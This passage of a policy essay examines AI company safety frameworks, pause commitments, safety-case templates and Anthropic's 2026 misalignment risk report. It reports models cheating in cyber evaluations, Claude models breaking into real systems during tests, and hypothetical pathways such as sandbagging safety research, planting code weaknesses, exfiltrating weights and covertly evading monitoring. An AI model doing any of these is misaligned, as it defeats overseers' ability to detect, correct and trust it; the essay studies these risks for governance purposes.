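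Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News. But one day's trading is poor evidence, especially as *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The competition argument still holds in a weaker form, because no AI company has shown that it could wait for years while its rivals carried on. A six-week pause is about 2% of the time Boeing spent certifying the 737 MAX. The pauses of two and six weeks fit Greenblatt's prediction that responsible companies would delay only briefly for safety. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, similarly says of OpenAI's first pause that keeping humans in charge will take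 more than a temporary pause by one company.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company gives up by pausing. Another commenter beneath StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third thinks an employee would expose a fake pause. Anthropic's other measures make the doubt less plausible. Nolan reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and is moving more than 100 others. Still, each company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and Anthropic has already dropped one commitment to pause from its safety policy.

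### Slowing every developer at once

If competition is what prevents longer delays, a rule that binds all competitors should make longer delays possible. In July 2026 staff at AI companies signed an open letter seeking government support for an international effort to "pace the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes this to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of ability.

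Amodei took up the phrase in September, writing that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He thinks researchers could now use the time well, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

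Amodei's November essay proposes legislation instead. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei also suggests either limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or blocking more capable models until their safeguards have improved to match. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers blocking models because it gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was necessary.

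A rule that blocks a model until its safeguards are good enough is close to certification in form. If the rule covered every American developer, none of them would fall behind the others by complying. Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves, and Amodei noted in September that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

A national rule would not bind Chinese developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, and Chinese developers kept their pace, two waits would use up a six-month lead. Amodei's answer therefore supports delays of months, but a national rule that imposed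 delays as long as Boeing's would require China to slow down too.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry set its own pace and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help the leader keep its position. Amodei himself says developers would benefit by gaining time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The leader's possible advantage is a reason for someone other than the leading company to write the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is a bad idea.

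Legislation is slow too. Amodei said in June that Congress can take years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. The executive branch can move faster, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models that same month. But Condon reports that President Trump, asked about AI by journalists in September, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

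## How are safety cases meant to turn company frameworks into assurance?

During a pause, someone still has to show that the model is safe. Company frameworks don't do this by themselves, and some of their defenders never expected them to. These defenders say developers wrote frameworks first because they lacked the methods for anything better. They see the frameworks as a temporary measure and safety cases as the way to move from them to established assurance.

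OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company treats as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings its own complexity. AISI has worked on the idea since August 2024, when it announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed at the time.

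Khlaaf and West want safety cases too, so the disagreement is about whether this route leads to real ones.

### What a safety case adds to a framework

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) set out the general design in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. Their co-authors include Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, who defended capability thresholds the same year. The paper points out that a framework covers all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system.

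A safety case in their design has four parts, which they illustrate with a hypothetical model that anyone with a free account can use. The scope describes the system and the conditions under which the argument holds. In the illustration, it allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for further training with roughly a tenth of the original computing power. If changes go beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. The objective states what "safe enough" means, for example a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The other two parts, the argument and the evidence, work as they do in other industries. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

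Buhl and colleagues see three roles for a safety case alongside a framework. First, it can record that the developer followed its framework for a particular model. Second, it can allow the developer to commit to an outcome when nobody yet knows which measures to specify. For example, OpenAI commits to having "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a High model, and it would argue in a safety case that it had done so. Third, the developer has to justify the framework itself. A model that scores below a capability threshold complies with the framework, but the developer must explain in the safety case why such a model is safe enough to release.

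The last of these goes furthest towards meeting the critique, since it would force a developer to defend its thresholds instead of just applying them. The scope is weaker, because Buhl and colleagues describe an operating context mainly by who can access the model and how, so "anyone with an account" counts as one. That may be enough for a claim about weapons, where the worry is what the most dangerous user could do. It doesn't help with the hospital summary that omits an allergy, because the scope doesn't mention hospitals. Buhl and colleagues accept that, as models become more capable, developers may have to fall back on cases for specific applications, which is close to what Khlaaf and West ask for.

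Safety cases spread in other industries partly because following rules had not been enough. Regulators used to prescribe designs, but after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave operators little reason to look for dangers the rules didn't cover. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases also suit frontier AI, because nobody knows which precise rules would make a model safe and developers hold most of the expertise.

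A reviewer has to judge every argument in a safety case on its merits, often in a long and confidential document, so a weak case may pass. Buhl and colleagues also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They want developers to start writing safety cases now, because the practice will improve the methods. But they advise decision-makers not to rely on the results until the methods are more robust.

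### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four types:

- **Inability:** the model can't cause the harm, even with no safeguards.
- **Control:** the safeguards around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves well.
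- **Deference:** other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, judge that the model is safe.

A developer can use an inability argument only while its model is weak enough, but according to Buhl and colleagues, this is the only type of argument with reasonably established methods. The available methods therefore work best for weaker models, which need them least. A trustworthiness argument is weaker if the model can tell when it is being evaluated, and a deference argument relies on the system giving the advice, which needs a safety argument of its own.

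### The cyber inability argument, claim by claim

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at GovAI and AISI worked out one inability argument in detail. Their template is an outline that a developer would fill in with its own results.

The top claim is that the model would pose no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer released it. The template leaves others to decide what is unacceptable, so it has room for the public limit that Khlaaf and West want. Goemans and colleagues also avoid stating the limit as a number, because attaching one to the test results then available would suggest more rigour than existed.

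The argument then divides cyberattacks into familiar and novel ones. For familiar attacks, the developer lists scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone without technical expertise tries to find and exploit security holes in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the next skill level in the template, "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer must test at least the easiest scenarios, on the reasoning that a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

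Nobody can test an attack on a real power grid, so the developer replaces the claim about real attacks with a claim about a test. The tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Each step from the test score back to the top claim rests on a further claim. Goemans and colleagues list evidence for most of these claims, as well as "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

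| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the right scenarios | Risk analysis by recognised experts, or their review of the developer's own | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The exercises predict success in real attacks | Expert judgement and experiments | The developer picks exercises that its model does badly on |
| The pass mark separates a novice from an apprentice | Trials of how people at each level score without the model | Volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives |
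| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results, with independent review | Somebody ran the test wrongly or misread the results |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of repeated attempts with better prompts, tools and extra training | Attackers have better techniques or data and keep them private |
| The model did not hide its ability | Extra training on correct solutions, which should bring out hidden skill | The extra training fails to bring it out |
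| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case and a plan for taking the model offline | Harm spreads faster than the developer responds, or the developer is reluctant to withdraw a product |

The template treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions attach probabilities. If each of the seven claims in the table has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are true is only 70%. To raise that chance to 99%, each claim would need about a 99.9% chance of being true. If any claim is false, this argument no longer shows that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

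The reasoning about easy scenarios is also doubtful. A model might give a novice no help and still let an expert attack ten times as often. Goemans and colleagues leave the scale and frequency of attacks to further research, and the 2025 study of nine kinds of cyberattack has since estimated both.

By 2026, several of the weak points in the table had become practical problems. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For an inability argument, this error may be on the safe side, because cheating often makes a model look more skilled than it is. AISI also found that summer that measured ability changes when evaluators raise the usual limits on an agent's computing power during a test. This is more serious, because a developer that tests on a small budget will underestimate a model that an attacker can afford to run for longer.

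The argument no longer works for the strongest models. In spring 2026 AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, the second model to do so. The developer of such a model has to argue from the model's safeguards or good behaviour instead, and the methods for doing so are less mature. The template is still usable for weaker models, and it identified in advance the assumptions that later failed, which a test score alone can't do.

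### The objection from York

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York think this line of work has borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the substance. Habli, a safety engineer, also helped to propose dynamic safety cases. Their March 2026 paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, begins with AI researchers' reason for using safety cases, which is that other safety-critical industries use them. The record of safety cases in those industries is evidence that they will work for AI only if AI researchers adopt some of the industries' methods along with the name.

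Researchers have borrowed some methods from other industries. Goemans and colleagues use an established notation and suggest STPA or failure modes and effects analysis to check that the developer has covered all the major risks. They also drew on templates for autonomous vehicles that Khlaaf herself had co-written in 2021. The appeal to other industries therefore still has some basis, but researchers have carried over mostly the form of the argument and much less of the engineering that should produce it.

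Feakins and colleagues are mainly concerned with that engineering. They object that AI researchers build safety cases to justify a release after the model already exists. In safety engineering, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Firing birds into it before release is one step among many. By contrast, a developer using the cyber template starts with a finished model and asks what it can't do, so the argument doesn't depend on whether anybody tried to make the model safer.

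In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case, drawn up after the type had been flying for some 30 years, missed the danger. The people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues cite the review for the term "paper safety", meaning a document that only confirms what its writers already believed. The accident supports their point about timing, but it also shows that an industry with decades of proper methods can produce a worthless safety case.

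They also find a fault in the cyber template's construction. The claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence is enough. This could be a slip in the diagram, since Goemans and colleagues do explain the evidence in their text, but trying to write the missing argument exposes a real gap. The monitoring and emergency plans show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond. To conclude that there is "no unacceptable risk", the developer would also have to show that little harm could happen before the response took effect. The WannaCry worm of 2017 reached about 200,000 computers in 150 countries in a weekend. If a model helped someone build a similar worm, taking the model offline after its release would not stop it from spreading.

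Clymer and colleagues limit their analysis to catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues also question this limit, asking whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it causes that much damage. In established assurance, an engineer records the hazard first and then estimates how severe the harm could be. Starting from severity makes the work manageable but leaves out the minor incidents that could warn of a major one.

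### What they would build instead

Feakins and colleagues offer a small case study of their own. They draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a method of diagramming safety arguments that was used for about three-quarters of British military aircraft by 2014. The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram places two hazardous events below that goal. In one, the model helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, it only pretends to share its developers' goals, which researchers call deceptive alignment. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each.

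Their treatment of weapons shows the intended reasoning. The model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training data, and there is too much data for anyone to remove all the dangerous material. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Users can sometimes get round this, so the developer adds further guardrails, such as training the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and training on human feedback can also make a model flatter its users. A named person, the risk owner, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and the developer records each step.

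An argument built this way still holds when a model becomes capable of causing harm, because it never relied on the model being weak. An outsider could also see from it which precautions the developer had skipped. But the structure can't supply missing evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Such test results are hard to rely on because models may recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. Several imperfect controls may also share a weakness.

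Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulty. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI, and they count the lack of agreed standards for deriving safety requirements among the biggest challenges. They also note that any chance of human extinction, however small, seems to make the risk infinite when an assessor multiplies likelihood by severity. They answer this with the ALARP principle, but its test of gross disproportion gives little guidance when nobody can bound the harm.

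### Building the case before the model is finished

The complaint about timing is only partly fair to Buhl and colleagues. They describe a safety case as a living document that a developer should start during design. An early sketch would show where the argument is weak, and the developer could filter the training data or change the training to strengthen it. After release, the developer would track whether the safeguards worked as well as estimated in the case. But they discuss this in one box of a long paper whose main example is the decision to deploy.

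*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2025), went further. According to Feakins and colleagues, it covers steps during development and the risk assessment underlying a safety case, and it proposes separate cases for separate stages, such as pretraining. They object that splitting the case loses the view of the whole system, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They also criticise the paper for implying that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think such arguments matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

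A separate case for each stage does give somebody the chance to say no before the next stage starts, whereas a single case finished at release comes too late to stop a dangerous training run. Developers can avoid the loss that Feakins and colleagues fear if each case carries forward the claims of the one before. For example, a developer might remove papers on dangerous viruses from the pretraining data and later give the model a tool for searching scientific journals. In the case for release, the developer would then have to re-examine its earlier claim that the model lacks this knowledge.

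OpenAI's September guidelines also move the decision earlier, from whether to release a model to whether to continue training it. This answers part of the objection from York, and it fits the incidents of 2026, several of which happened before any release. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model was misaligned. OpenAI describes them as initial and says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

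### Doubts inside the field

Ryan Greenblatt, who doubted that companies could make high-assurance safety cases in time, also objects to how writing a safety case affects people's thinking. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that it trains them to argue for safety when they should be collecting evidence about the risk. An employee assigned to write a safety case has failed if she concludes that the model is unsafe, whereas one assigned to estimate the risk can answer "about 5%" and still have done her job well.

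Feakins and colleagues treat Greenblatt's point as a version of their own complaint. In their view, he is describing paper safety, whereas a properly made safety case gathers evidence about risk from the start. This answers him only in part, because the Nimrod case suggests that engineers who have spent three years building a system may want to believe it is safe even more than a team that first sees it a week before launch.

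The better protection is to separate the people who write a case from those who attack it. Buhl and colleagues want different parts of a company to write, review and stress-test each case, and want outsiders involved too. Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that safety engineers devised risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. Their objection concerns the idea's history more than its usefulness. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument about scheming found gaps by writing similar counter-cases.

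Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) raise another doubt in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They read British defence standards from 1997 as requiring only a single compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, since the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until a system is decommissioned. They suspect the misunderstanding comes from how AI researchers have presented safety cases. If so, the critics' worry about borrowed terms applies to AI researchers as well as military officials.

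### Practice first, standards later

Britain has adopted the scaffolding approach as a plan. On 22 September 2026 the prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains that AI progress has outpaced several practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI intends to work out better practices with developers and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. These could later inform formal technical standards, but AISI is not seeking to make them compulsory.

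The order of work is consistent with what AISI's director said the year before. He was reported as saying that nobody should expect mature standards for current applications while developers are looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*).

Starting with practice has a precedent, since the first edition of IEC 61508 also followed years of joint work by industry. For AI, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use safety cases to judge the most advanced models, where nobody knows the right rules. As the frontier moved on, the regulator would turn the practices that had worked into fixed rules for later models of similar ability. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar proposal by Clymer and colleagues, arguing that safety cases exist to allow flexible arguments suited to their context. But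 they also want industry standards for particular hazards, like those that carmakers follow. The two positions are compatible if the rules set a minimum and the developer still has to argue that its own system is safe.

When the nuclear and offshore industries developed their safety cases, a regulator could refuse permission to operate. But AISI is not a regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out. It will therefore depend on developers to adopt the practices it recommends, and a developer that finds them too burdensome can decline. The committee also lists the absence of evidence of safety before release among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

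## Have company frameworks become safety cases?

If the people who call the frameworks scaffolding are right, successive versions should bind a company more tightly and come closer to an argument that a particular system is safe. Companies have now been revising their frameworks for three years, which is long enough to check this prediction.

### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic made the boldest promises. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models and precautions into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards weren't ready, and to define each level before its models reached the one below.

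Three months later, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which let the company deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to write frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

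Anthropic started adjusting its promises within about a year. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, extended the time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also stopped requiring stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, and required only more tests. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that, in the policy's first year, it finished one round of tests three days late and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. These lapses were small and Anthropic volunteered them, but one lesson it drew was that its rules needed to be more flexible.

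Version 2.0 also moved closer to safety cases. It required Anthropic to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds, whereas Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic credited safety case methods as an inspiration for the new process.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for the first time. The same month, it narrowed that level's security requirements so that they no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

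### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's framework required it to write an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The case had to identify the main dangers from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. This requirement was the nearest thing to a compulsory safety case in the early frameworks, and by early 2026 it was close to taking effect.

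On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer contained the obligation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also dropped the commitment to pause. The most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from state-backed theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to do so itself if other developers don't.

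In return, Anthropic added regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on but is not bound to meet. By April it had met two of these goals by launching research projects on unconventional ways to secure its systems and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to take very burdensome measures or pause, so the company had an incentive not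 to declare it.

The announcement about Opus 4.6 shows that this incentive was a real concern, since the people making an admittedly subjective judgement worked for the company that stood to lose from an unfavourable result. Other industries face the same incentive and usually deal with it by having somebody else make the judgement, whereas Anthropic continued to make the judgement itself and removed the consequence attached to it.

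A harder problem behind both reasons is that a company may be unable to show either that a risk is low or that it is high. Anthropic activated its level 3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that its model added little to the danger from biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. A company that paused in this position might not convince anyone else that there was an emergency. Under established assurance, a system that nobody has shown to be safe does not go into service, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic decides whether it does.

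GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first, because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and gave other companies an excuse to weaken their own promises. They came round to it partly because the old commitment had always had an escape clause if competitors were less careful. Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was firmer than it was, and they thought an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still complained that Anthropic would be judging its own work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that everything depends on trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

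GovAI also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. Anthropic has since campaigned more, through its legislative proposal in June and Amodei's essays in the autumn.

### What the July 2026 version requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, was the fifth version in under five months. Oversight has become stronger in some ways. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company, can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. But internal review has become weaker, because version 3.0 required separate internal reviewers to comment on each report and version 3.4 requires only that Anthropic ask for internal feedback. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed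 its own procedures, but does not check whether the results were safe.

Anthropic has kept a conditional form of the pause. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic loses its lead.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled in a year. This doesn't settle whether the second condition is met, because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the policy compares overall progress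 with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. But meeting the definition is no longer a remote possibility. Once a model meets it, Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any risk report whose public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Earlier versions listed hacking as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed the reference without explanation. The threshold for misalignment would cover some attacks that a model starts on its own, but none of the four thresholds covers a criminal who uses a model for hacking. This is odd, because the law that Anthropic proposed in 2026 would require developers to test for that risk.

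Since version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic has committed to maintain its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. In August it disclosed a serious lapse in which contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the filters that block help with such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

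| Promise | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework (twenty companies, from 2024) | Partly kept: METR counted twelve by December 2025 |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready (Anthropic, 2023) | Dropped, except under conditions that depend on competitors |
| Define each safety level in advance (Anthropic, 2023) | Dropped: Anthropic never clearly defined level 4 |
| Write an affirmative case about misalignment (Anthropic, before 2026) | Dropped before it took effect, and partly replaced by risk reports |
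| Apply level 3 protections when models need them (Anthropic, 2023) | Kept, with a narrower security standard and the lapse over contractors |
| Release only models with medium risk or less (OpenAI, 2023) | Weakened: OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and could adjust its safeguards if a competitor's were weaker |

The promises that have lasted best are about what a company publishes or the protections it already has. Most of the promises that companies dropped or weakened were about what they would refuse to do. Companies have acted better than this suggests, since both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training in 2026. But Anthropic delayed at its own discretion, and frameworks were supposed to improve on company discretion.

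### The argument in the August 2026 risk report

Before it had to write risk reports, Anthropic practised with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the models that the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 and found a very low but not negligible risk that a misaligned model would contribute to a later catastrophe. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low as well, but higher than for earlier models, and said it needed to speed up its work on safeguards.

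The 186-page August report mainly concerns Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used internally and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company was also less confident in assessing Model 2's abilities, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

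The report's most formal argument is about misalignment, though it also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a blog post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs this argument. The argument begins with eight pathways to catastrophe. A model might, for example, hold back effort on safety research, plant weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, copy its own weights to outside computers, or undermine decisions inside a government.

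Anthropic then divides the risk into two types: misalignment it has already seen and severe misalignment it may have missed. The second type could affect the model's behaviour in almost every situation or only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if nothing stopped it and by the chance that safeguards fail.

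| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen it | Low (claim 2) | Low (claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (claim 3) | Not estimated | Somewhat low (claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and dependent on context | Low when combined with harm (claim 4) | Included in claim 4 | Low (claim 5) |

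Two further claims deal with what the table leaves out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important dangers, and claim 8 is that people or models are unlikely to have deliberately misaligned a model.

Claim 1, which supports most of the others, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without getting caught. Nobody has seen severe misconduct, which is good evidence that there is little of it if the models can't hide it, but much weaker evidence if they can.

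Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that claim 1 is false. If the claim is true, the clean record leaves only a 0.1% chance of severe, pervasive misalignment. If it is false, the chance is still 10%. The overall chance is then about 0.6%, and more than four-fifths of that comes from the possibility that claim 1 is false. Anthropic could run many more ordinary tests without reducing the total much, because those tests would provide little evidence about misalignment if claim 1 is false.

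Claim 3 shows the same dependence. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: earlier models, experiments in deliberately training misaligned models, its training process, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says two of these make severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent, but a model that was good at hiding its misalignment would weaken several at once. Claim 6 offers limited help, since Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe if this kind of misalignment exists.

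The argument about safeguards in claim 5 is that a misaligned model would probably try to cause harm more than once, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would detect at least one, and Anthropic would then act in time. If monitoring catches one attempt in five, it has an 89% chance of catching a model that makes ten separate attempts, but only a 20% chance of catching a model that makes one. Anthropic therefore argues separately about harm it couldn't reverse, such as a model escaping with its own weights, because a single successful attempt could be enough.

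Anthropic lists four limitations. The first is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, so its most important claim might be wrong. The others are that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks, and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Listing these is good practice, but a reader still can't tell how much each should raise the estimate.

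The evidence about known misalignment was also incomplete. When Anthropic published the report, it had not reviewed the transcripts of an AISI test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the search had missed.

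In all four cases Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so these were not attempts to deceive anyone. But the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though the model did not hide it, which casts some doubt on the detection step in claim 5. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not know about it when it published its sabotage report on that model in February. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious, which is much stronger evidence than it had in August.

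Claim 7 is the weakest part of the argument by the standards of safety engineering. As the LessWrong blogger reads it, Anthropic's case that its list is complete amounts to having tried its best to think of pathways. Established methods such as STPA are designed to make that search systematic. They can't guarantee a complete list either, but they record where the analysts looked.

### Is the risk report a safety case?

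The definition of a safety case has several parts, and the August report meets some of them.

| Part of the definition | The August 2026 report |
|---|---|
| A structured argument | Yes for misalignment, less so for the other dangers |
| Backed by evidence | Yes, though much of the evidence is that nobody has seen severe misconduct |
| About a system | Partly: it treats two main models together, as they stood on 15 July |
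| For a given use and operating context | Partly: it is detailed about Anthropic's own use of the models and thinner about customers' use |
| Showing that the system is acceptably safe | No: it rates the risk, and Anthropic judges whether the benefits justify it |

The match is closest for Anthropic's internal use of its models, where the company knows which tools a model can reach and who checks its work. A frontier developer can therefore meet Khlaaf and West's demand for a defined operating context for part of its work.

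The last row shows the biggest difference. A risk report has no equivalent of an operator failing to complete a safety case. Anthropic could conclude that the risk was high and still go ahead, provided it explained why the benefits justified the risk. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with competitors.

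When Greenblatt argued for risk reports over safety cases, he predicted that this freedom would make it easier for employees to report bad news, because they don't need a particular answer. In August they reported a higher risk and the lapse over contractors. A team that needed the report to get permission would have had a reason to describe both more gently. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, writes as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

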